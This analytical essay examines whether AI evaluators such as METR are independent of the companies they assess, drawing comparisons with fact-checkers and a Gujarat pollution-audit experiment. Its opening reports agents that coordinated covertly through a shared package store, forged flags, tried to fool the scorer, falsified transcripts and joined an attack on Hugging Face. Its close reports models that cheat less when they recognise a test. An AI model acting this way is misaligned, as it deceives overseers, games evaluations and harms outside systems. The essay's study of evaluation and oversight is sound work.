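METR described its dealings with a company in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tests. Each agent had to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible to complete. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and began using the store to communicate. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

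Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the flags. But they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR studied, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

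On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR then worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and ended with about 1,300. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

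The scope of METR's investigation excluded some of the most important questions: how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators were not asked to look into either.

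METR took no payment, but over six days OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 of free credits, which it used to run OpenAI's models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) for donors put the amount that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of in 2026 at about $5 million, so the credits were worth about 8 percent of that amount.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a newsletter essay, argues that an evaluator that accepts such credits is not financially independent, because AI companies mainly sell use of their models. That is partly right. METR can't pay salaries with credits, and Gyges doesn't suspect it of reselling them, but the company can limit how deep an investigation goes by rationing them. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens (fragments of text) per minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million.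 METR found the increases very helpful, since most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read.

The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Stan (2026) pointed out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that this model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Some of the agents that used the message board ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and they produced 122 of the transcripts. METR warned that its AI readers had worse judgment than human researchers and had missed some of the tampering. A competitor's model would have been more independent, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to let the competitor process the private reasoning of an unreleased model.

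OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. It limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR reported that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In a footnote, METR said that it needs good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its findings.

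Political reporters at the *St. Petersburg Times* had a similar worry about offending officials. PolitiFact solved this by giving fact-checking to people who didn't need those officials' goodwill. METR can't do the same, because nobody could have investigated the attack properly without OpenAI's records.

METR's report was unflattering to OpenAI, whose agents had coordinated for days on a system meant to isolate them, but OpenAI still benefited from it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. On the forum LessWrong, where METR's report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety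 Board has after an American plane crash. The board can legally demand evidence without an airline's invitation.

### What Anthropic lets METR see and publish

METR's control over what it publishes has varied from one assessment to the next. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none of them could veto it. But when METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, Anthropic could edit the text. Anthropic could also have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an October review of its safety claims by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR got better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared in November.

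| Published in 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| May, four-company risk report | Its most capable internal models and other non-public information | Leave the project silently, or redact its own information |
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 business days with the model | Review and edit |
| October, review of safety claims | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact, though it did neither |
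| November, AI research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers |

Companies could withdraw from METR's May report without the report disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR also noted redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

After October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that the six-person team had company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic could not veto METR's risk analysis.

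Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part. It's hard to see how people who work in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its data could meet the operational part. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm with which it announced a business partnership in December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks evaluators not to do other significant business with frontier AI companies.

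More access did not mean that the public learned more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November conclusions, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is plausible because the assessment was about how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, but nobody outside the two organizations can check it. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

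A fact-checker whose verdicts rested mainly on secret documents could not remain an IFCN signatory, but readers of METR's November report have to trust METR's judgment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by one of the Hugging Face investigators, argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of such trust. Cotra thought it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

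### Colleagues, friends and spouses

In September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026, Axios) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano is a safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. A METR spokesperson said that he joined the board after the investigation ended. If so, the investigator was not judging an organization that a spouse helped to govern. That leaves open whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the seat during the investigation. Curi reported no sign that the marriage had affected the findings.

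Transluce's policy shows how hard it is to write a rule for such cases. At a minimum, Transluce takes people off an evaluation if they work for the company being evaluated or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse. This rule would not necessarily cover a spouse's unpaid seat on the company's board, but staff must report potential conflicts, and Transluce can take them off an evaluation for other reasons.

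METR has acknowledged, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies." It also works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. People in the industry reply that AI research has always been a small community and that former employees of AI companies know how to test models. Both points are true, which makes the problem hard to solve. An evaluator that hired people from other fields could avoid these ties but might miss what an experienced researcher would notice.

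The evaluators are also connected to one another. Bak-Coleman traced several of these links and found, for example, that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum, once advised OpenAI on policy. Hedley later directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. If METR and Transluce reached the same conclusion about a model, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups. Uscinski made the same objection to fact-checkers who confirmed one another's verdicts.

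### The case for capture

Gyges and Bak-Coleman both conclude from these ties that the evaluators are not meaningfully independent. Gyges focuses on METR's relationship with Anthropic, while Bak-Coleman writes about the forum as a whole.

Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would fail that test. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. Staff have to write down every potential conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published the details. Bak-Coleman challenges METR on this point by asking how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. The policy can deal with one conflicted investigator, but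 it works less well if most of the qualified replacements also have friends at the company.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, according to Gyges, and its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center. More recently, METR received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND tacitly understood where the money would go, but admits having no proof.

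METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, but its policy doesn't cover money from a company's investors that reaches METR through a foundation. Still, each intermediary weakens the control an investor could have. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaire investors have moved their shares into charities, and answers that public perception matters as well as actual influence. That is a fair point about legitimacy, but it doesn't show that any donor has tried to change a finding.

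Gyges also argues that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR could not supervise all of Anthropic, but it has not promised to. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not audited anyone's models or claimed to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability." On this point Gyges is really disagreeing with Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, although those supervisors have legal authority.

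METR has most trouble answering the argument that Anthropic has power over it, since Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. Gyges infers that METR's staff know this and will behave accordingly, and METR's own accounts partly confirm it. In its four-company report, METR disclosed that the need for good relationships had led it to offer the silent exit and to contest relatively few redactions. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, though many readers would have wanted them.

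These admissions are better evidence of influence than the marriages and grants, because they describe what METR did differently. The influence they describe is modest, since an editor might cut a weak claim from any report. But METR had a motive to judge such claims weak, and readers never saw the ones it left out. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, which a thoroughly captured evaluator would be unlikely to make.

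### What METR's critical reviews prove

The October review is the best evidence against the critics. Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

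Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not. After hearing from Anthropic, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. This disproves the strongest version of the charge, that METR will not criticize Anthropic or that Anthropic will not let it.

METR also criticized a February 2026 report from Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then.

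We cannot tell how often METR has been too lenient, even from three critical reviews. In both the October and November reviews, METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the immediate danger was low. A company can tolerate that kind of criticism and may even benefit from it, because agreement from a critical evaluator is more convincing. The reviews would be stronger evidence if METR had told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic had then invited METR back.

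We also can't observe what METR would have written if Anthropic had no say over its future access. To measure the effect of that control, someone would have to randomly assign evaluators to different terms and compare their reports with the truth. Economists have done this with auditors in another industry.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to undergo a yearly pollution audit by a private firm. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change this for a random 233 of 473 plants over two years. At those plants:

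- the researchers assigned the auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditor's work;
- in the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

The other 240 plants kept the ordinary system, and the researchers took their own measurements at plants in both groups.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported an implausible number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the difference did not come from hiring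 more honest people. Plants audited under the new rules responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

This experiment is much stronger evidence than any list of ties between evaluators and companies, because chance decided which plants got the new rules. It shows that the terms of an audit can cause false reports and that better terms can reduce them. But every plant in the reformed group got randomly assigned auditors, the central fund and the repeat measurements together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

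Unlike the Gujarat auditors, AI evaluators mostly don't take fees from the companies they assess, and many of them chose the work because they worry about AI, so outright fabrication seems much less likely. But their findings are harder to check. A technician can verify an auditor's emissions reading by measuring the chimney again, whereas a second team checking a finding that a model does not deceive its developers would need the same access as the first and might still disagree about what the evidence means.

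### Changing who chooses the evaluator

AI companies could copy the Gujarat reform's central fund more easily than its other parts. Each company would pay into a pool, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and an independent board would hire the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse could take the board's role. The philanthropic pools that already support METR combine money from donors, not from the companies under assessment.

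A pool would make it harder for one company to punish one evaluator, but companies could still leave. Meta's payments to fact-checkers were voluntary, and a voluntary fund would last only as long as the companies found it worth the cost. A levy required by law would be more secure. The pool could also buy computing at ordinary prices to test released models, but only OpenAI can provide time on its unreleased models. The companies would therefore have to contribute access to unreleased models as well as money.

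Since METR already refuses the companies' money, it would probably gain more from random assignment. If a board drew the next evaluator from a list, METR would have no reason to be gentle with Anthropic in the hope of an invitation. But the list would be short, because few organizations can investigate a thousand transcripts of AI agents attacking a website. Those organizations also specialize in different things, so the board could draw at random among the groups qualified for each subject and exclude anyone with a serious conflict of interest. OpenAI, for example, might reasonably object to opening its records to a group that gets a third of its income from Anthropic's employees.

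Protection from retaliation could start sooner, because a company can write it into a contract. A stronger promise than the one in the forum's letter would guarantee access for several years, let the company end it early only for a stated reason, such as a security breach, and have an outside arbitrator settle disputes. OpenAI's first embedded assessments run for weeks or months, so OpenAI can end the relationship without retaliating, by letting the agreement expire.

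California's SB 813 will change who approves evaluators, but not necessarily who chooses among them. Stan reported that it requires a state agency to certify independent verification organizations by January 1, 2028. Gujarat's auditors were also certified by the state, but under the ordinary system they reported that plants breaking the law were obeying it.

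## Are AI evaluators being accused of bias as fact-checkers were?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and gave METR as an example. Within days, the *New York Post* published *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), which called METR's staff "woke elitists" and traced the organization's roots to leading figures in effective altruism.

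Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how their time and money can do the most good. It became known for causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Many members now consider catastrophic risk from AI just as urgent, so the movement's donors fund much of the work on that risk.

### What officials have said

Several members of the Trump administration attacked effective altruism that month. The table draws on Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026), and reporting by Curi.

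| Critic | Office | Charge | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Hegseth | Secretary of defense | "Sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm" the military | Effective altruism |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | A "pretty dystopian" ideology | Effective altruism and the push for AI safety |
| David Sacks | Trump adviser and former AI czar | A "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Groups linked to effective altruism |
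| An unnamed political adviser | None | It "built the AI-doom pipeline" | Effective altruism and Amodei |
| Unnamed White House officials | White House staff | Too close to the top AI companies | Existing safety and benchmarking groups |

Only the officials in the last row were talking about evaluators, and they objected to evaluators' ties to companies. Curi also reported attacks on people at METR for ties to effective altruism, but did not attribute those attacks to any official. So far, the administration has mostly quarreled with the effective altruism movement and with Anthropic.

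The unnamed adviser made the charge in a memo that circulated inside the White House. Under the label "The Anthropic knot," the adviser connected Amodei to effective altruism through his sister and her husband, who once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. The adviser also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families," mocking some members' interest in whether shrimp are conscious. The adviser does not work for the White House, so the memo is evidence of what some of Trump's allies wanted him to think rather than of his policy.

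The attacks were part of an argument over whether to slow AI down. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an online effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy. That month, Trump dismissed the idea that AI might take over: "The whole thing is a hoax." An evaluator who reports such a risk therefore contradicts the president, much as PolitiFact did when it rated his statements.

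Sacks had made a similar accusation a year earlier. According to Fortune (2025), he said that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this gap to show what the donations did. Sacks had better support in the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. Fortune reported that Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation of AI or a moratorium, and had traced much of their money to a few donors in the movement. But those groups campaign for policies, while METR tests models.

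Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and her brother has also said he is not a member. METR's replies in Curi's article were about its refusal of company money and when Paul Christiano was appointed to the OpenAI foundation's board. These replies address the charge of a conflict of interest, but someone with no financial conflict can still share the outlook that critics object to.

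### What the White House wants instead

A White House official told Curi that AI companies have the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they want. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, and companies so worried about their models were free to slow them down. Sacks also put the responsibility on developers and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic."

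Others suggested different judges. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. A rival would understand the technology and have no reason to be lenient, but it would gain by exaggerating flaws and would learn its competitor's secrets. Facebook faced a milder version of this problem when it let *The Weekly Standard* rate an article by a liberal site. A former Trump adviser wanted John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, to serve as a judge. Carmack's reputation might help, but one person could not monitor several companies.

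Ordinary contractors are a more practical choice. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many existing evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary with the prompt. Syphard's firm sells a competing service, but these are real gaps. Hiring a contractor would avoid the ties to effective altruism, though a firm that sells to the government has its own reasons not to offend officials.

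The government could also do the testing itself. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing center, which is supposed to be independent, were informally reporting to a White House office. If that office can influence what the center tests or publishes, the center will be easier to accuse of political bias than METR is.

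The Trump administration is hostile to effective altruism but has not rejected outside evaluation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the White House accord of September 29 calls for outside evaluators as one of its "four layers of controls and auditing." Emil Michael, who had called effective altruism's ideology dystopian two weeks earlier, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees AI. Stan reported that Michael attended the meeting that produced the December deadline for hiring auditors. Trump's officials treated fact-checking itself as censorship, but with AI they seem to object mainly to who might do the evaluating.

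### Looking for catastrophes

Critics accused PolitiFact of choosing claims that made Republicans look bad, and they could call this a broken promise because PolitiFact had promised to treat both parties fairly. METR has a narrower subject and never promised to give equal attention to every harm. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the Trump administration, describes its work as assessing capabilities that could pose "catastrophic risks to public safety and national security."

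The complaint is stronger when applied to the field as a whole. If the best-known evaluators and their donors care most about catastrophes, harms that people already experience may get less attention. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could neglect "the AI harms that most impact people." It cited a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Bak-Coleman dismissed predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims." Neither was defending Trump's policy, so this criticism does not come from only one party.

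It also doesn't fit every evaluator. One example in Bak-Coleman's critique of AEF-1 is a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o and dealt with mental health, an everyday kind of harm.

### Do evaluators think alike?

Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. The survey covered the movement, not METR, whose staff would resemble the liberal newsrooms that conservatives complained about only if they were typical effective altruists. Inferring their politics from the survey is the same kind of guess that Gurwinder made about fact-checkers from their funding. Barrabi wrote that the group believed in open borders. Even if every METR employee did, it is hard to see how this would affect a test of whether a model can break into a computer.

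A shared belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is more relevant to whether evaluators are biased. People who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to spend their careers measuring it, so evaluators probably worry about AI more than most computer scientists do.

An evaluator's opinions can influence some findings more than others. METR's best-known measurement, the "time horizon," compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. An evaluator's opinions have little influence on whether a program runs. They could have much more influence on whether Anthropic's argument for its models' safety is judged "adequate," which was the question in METR's October review. Fact-checkers similarly agreed on plain falsehoods but disagreed over what was "Half True."

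Researchers tested fact-checkers for bias by asking politically balanced groups of ordinary people to judge the same articles. The nearest equivalent for METR would be to give its evidence to researchers who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. That is possible for tests of released models, but much harder for an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack, because the public report could quote little of the agents' reasoning.

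### Whom the findings help

Both sides could use METR's November assessment of Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The finding gave people who wanted regulation new evidence that progress was getting out of hand, but it also embarrassed Amodei, whom Barrabi had portrayed as METR's patron.

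Two weeks later METR published results that pointed the other way, after adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon measurements. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by these weaknesses and called the new kind of test a welcome change.

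An organization that wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to publish this result. METR's researchers may have judged the AI systems harshly because such systems might one day do their jobs, but the result still helps people who expect AI to progress more slowly. The two reports show that METR's findings do not all favor the same side, though they do not prove that it is evenhanded. PolitiFact's findings did not all favor one side either, since it named Obama's promise the Lie of the Year.

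### The charge of leniency

Other critics think evaluators are too easy on AI companies. Gyges argued that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic was "so suspicious" that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight. On this view, Anthropic gets the credibility of having a watchdog while keeping the power to dismiss it. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, made a similar but milder point to Curi, saying that companies' plans for reporting incidents depended on goodwill and that this was not enough.

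METR could exaggerate what models will do in future and still be too trusting about what Anthropic does today, so being attacked for both alarmism and leniency doesn't show that it is getting things about right. The two criticisms are also compatible in the White House memo's account, which portrays Anthropic itself as a product of effective altruism. If the company and its evaluator share the same fears, the evaluator could confirm the company's warnings about AI and miss the company's own failings.

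Fact-checkers were rarely accused of being both too harsh and too lenient. Critics who called them partisan usually thought they were too hard on the people they checked. Critics did not accuse PolitiFact, for example, of making Republican senators look honest by checking them. An evaluator's approval is worth money to an AI company, so critics have good reason to ask whether evaluators are too lenient as well as too harsh.

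### Does fear of AI divide by party?

Fact-checkers had the most trouble with people who already distrusted them, who in the United States were mostly Republicans. AI evaluators would have similar trouble if one party came to believe that the other had invented the danger evaluators study.

The available polling suggests that the fear is too common to be confined to one party. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But this total doesn't show how much the parties differ. If the public were half Republican and half Democratic, 63 percent could mean 60 percent of one party and 66 percent of the other, or 36 percent and 90 percent.

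Other evidence suggests the gap is not yet wide. Curi and Caputo reported that both concern about AI safety and criticism of effective altruism had become bipartisan. One Democratic donor, who had also invested in an AI company, called the movement's beliefs "crazy." Forlini observed that fear of AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, contrary to the campaign's aim.

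But a Republican who thinks AI is dangerous may still distrust METR, believing that effective altruists should not be the ones to measure the danger, particularly after hearing this from Republican officials. Forlini reported worries that the attacks could break up the agreement forming on AI rules. Evaluators have a chance to win Republicans' trust before opinions harden. Fact-checkers did not attempt this on any scale until 2017, when PolitiFact made trips to meet readers.

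### Possible defenses

One defense is to hire people who disagree. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum already asks companies to embed several organizations. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face. These organizations have different expertise, but a biosecurity group and a consulting firm could both share METR's view of AI risk. To answer the charge of a shared outlook, Anthropic would need to invite someone who thinks METR's fears are overblown.

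Fact-checkers twice tried to include people with opposing views, with poor results. Facebook admitted *The Weekly Standard* to its fact-checking program, and PolitiFact hired two reader advocates. Neither arrangement required people who disagreed to reach a verdict together. Scientists have a better method, called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test that both accept before either knows the result. For example, an evaluator worried about AI and a skeptic could agree on what a model would have to do for both to call it deceptive.

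Evaluators could also publish their disagreements, as the forum's letter recommends. Fact-checkers mostly did not do this. PolitiFact's editors decide on one rating, and it was mainly academics who worked out how often different fact-checkers disagreed. If two of five evaluators thought a safeguard was inadequate, readers would learn more from the split than from a compromise. But a company could quote the most favorable opinion in its advertising.

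The third defense is to register methods in advance. Before testing a model, the evaluator would write down its questions, its tests, and which results would count as dangerous. Critics could then check whether it had changed that threshold after seeing the scores. The IFCN makes fact-checkers publish their general methods, but they do not register a plan for each claim, and a journalist checking a debate the same evening would hardly have time to. Evaluators usually plan their tests over weeks, so registration would suit them better.

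If an evaluator published its test plan in advance, a company could train its model to pass the test. The evaluator can avoid this by first publishing only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from the document. When the evaluator later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code, which will not match the original if even one word has changed.

Registration works less well for investigating an incident. A plan that set on the first day which evidence to examine would have excluded most of the transcripts the Hugging Face investigators later used. Investigators could instead record each change to the plan, with its date and reason, and publish that record with their findings.

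## Where does the comparison fail?

Meta paid fact-checkers to rate its users' posts, while an AI company gives evaluators access to judge its own product. Meta had little reason to care how a fact-checker rated the claim that sliced onions in your socks detoxify you, because its profits did not depend on whether the claim was true. OpenAI has much more at stake when an evaluator examines its newest model, because a bad finding could delay a release, alarm customers or bring in regulators.

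Facebook's record suggests that a company's stake in the answer matters. Its staff seem to have interfered mostly on behalf of influential users, and they could lift a penalty without changing the fact-checker's article. An AI company can't separate the penalty from the finding so easily, because the published report itself harms the company. Its options are to accept, edit or suppress the report.

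An AI developer can influence an evaluator's report without making a threat, because evaluators hope to be invited back. METR has admitted that such concerns affected some of its judgment calls. Some evaluators are less exposed. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat" to Redwood.

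Fact-checkers mostly kept control of their verdicts and then lost Meta's funding. For AI evaluators, the greater danger is that they keep their access and become less willing to criticize. Overly gentle reports would be harder to notice than the end of Meta's program, which the company announced.

### Private systems and tests that few can repeat

Anyone who doubted PolitiFact's verdict on Oregon's trade could look up the figures, but few readers can repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model. Even the evaluators get little time with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders typically had access for days rather than weeks. Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

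Waiting for the public release solves only part of the problem. The safeguards on a commercial model can hide what it could do without them, and limits on use may leave testers with too few results for statistical significance. Testers also can't repeat a test exactly if the company has replaced that version of the model. Brundage and colleagues add that confidential contracts often keep important details of the method out of public reports.

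Researchers could test fact-checkers by comparing hundreds of their verdicts. They can't test METR's November assessment of Anthropic this way, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Critics who can't check the findings will tend to scrutinize the people behind them, as Gyges and Bak-Coleman did when they wrote about evaluators' friendships, jobs and donors. Evaluators therefore have a harder time answering accusations of bias than fact-checkers did, because fact-checkers could point to their sources.

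But the same secrecy makes evaluators harder to replace. Political reporters could take over the *Washington Post*'s fact-checks, whereas any reporter would have needed OpenAI's permission to read its agents' transcripts.

### Judging what might happen

Fact-checkers can usually avoid rating predictions, as Uscinski and Butler thought they should, but evaluators often can't. For example, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

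An error in such an estimate can take a long time to discover. Suppose an evaluator thinks each new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the true chance is 5 percent. The chance that 20 models in a row cause no catastrophe is about 82 percent (0.99²⁰) under the evaluator's estimate and about 36 percent (0.95²⁰) at the true rate. Twenty releases without a catastrophe would therefore be some evidence for the lower estimate, but would not rule out the higher one.

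PolitiFact could build a record of accuracy within a few months, but AI evaluators may have to win trust in their forecasts without one. If an evaluator warns of a 5 percent risk of disaster, the disaster usually won't happen, and critics will call the warning alarmist even if it was correct. Evaluators' reputations are therefore likely to stay in dispute for longer, then change suddenly if a disaster does happen.

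This applies less to their work on the present, such as testing whether a model can break into a computer, or on the past, such as the Hugging Face investigation.

### Models that recognize a test

A politician who knows PolitiFact is listening may speak more carefully, but that doesn't make the fact-check less accurate. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the evaluator will be wrong about how it behaves in use.

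In January 2026, Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misbehavior. But the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo decided the results were little evidence either way. It declined to give a formal assessment, as Anthropic disclosed in its report on the model.

UK AISI also tested Opus 4.6, over three working days. In its scenarios, the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for two earlier models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model hasn't detected a test just because it doesn't mention one.

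It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect from models trying to look good. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

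A week later, peralice (2026) reported a more worrying result in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that gave Anthropic's models an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice called it very tentative. If it holds up, reassuring results from older models may not apply to newer ones.

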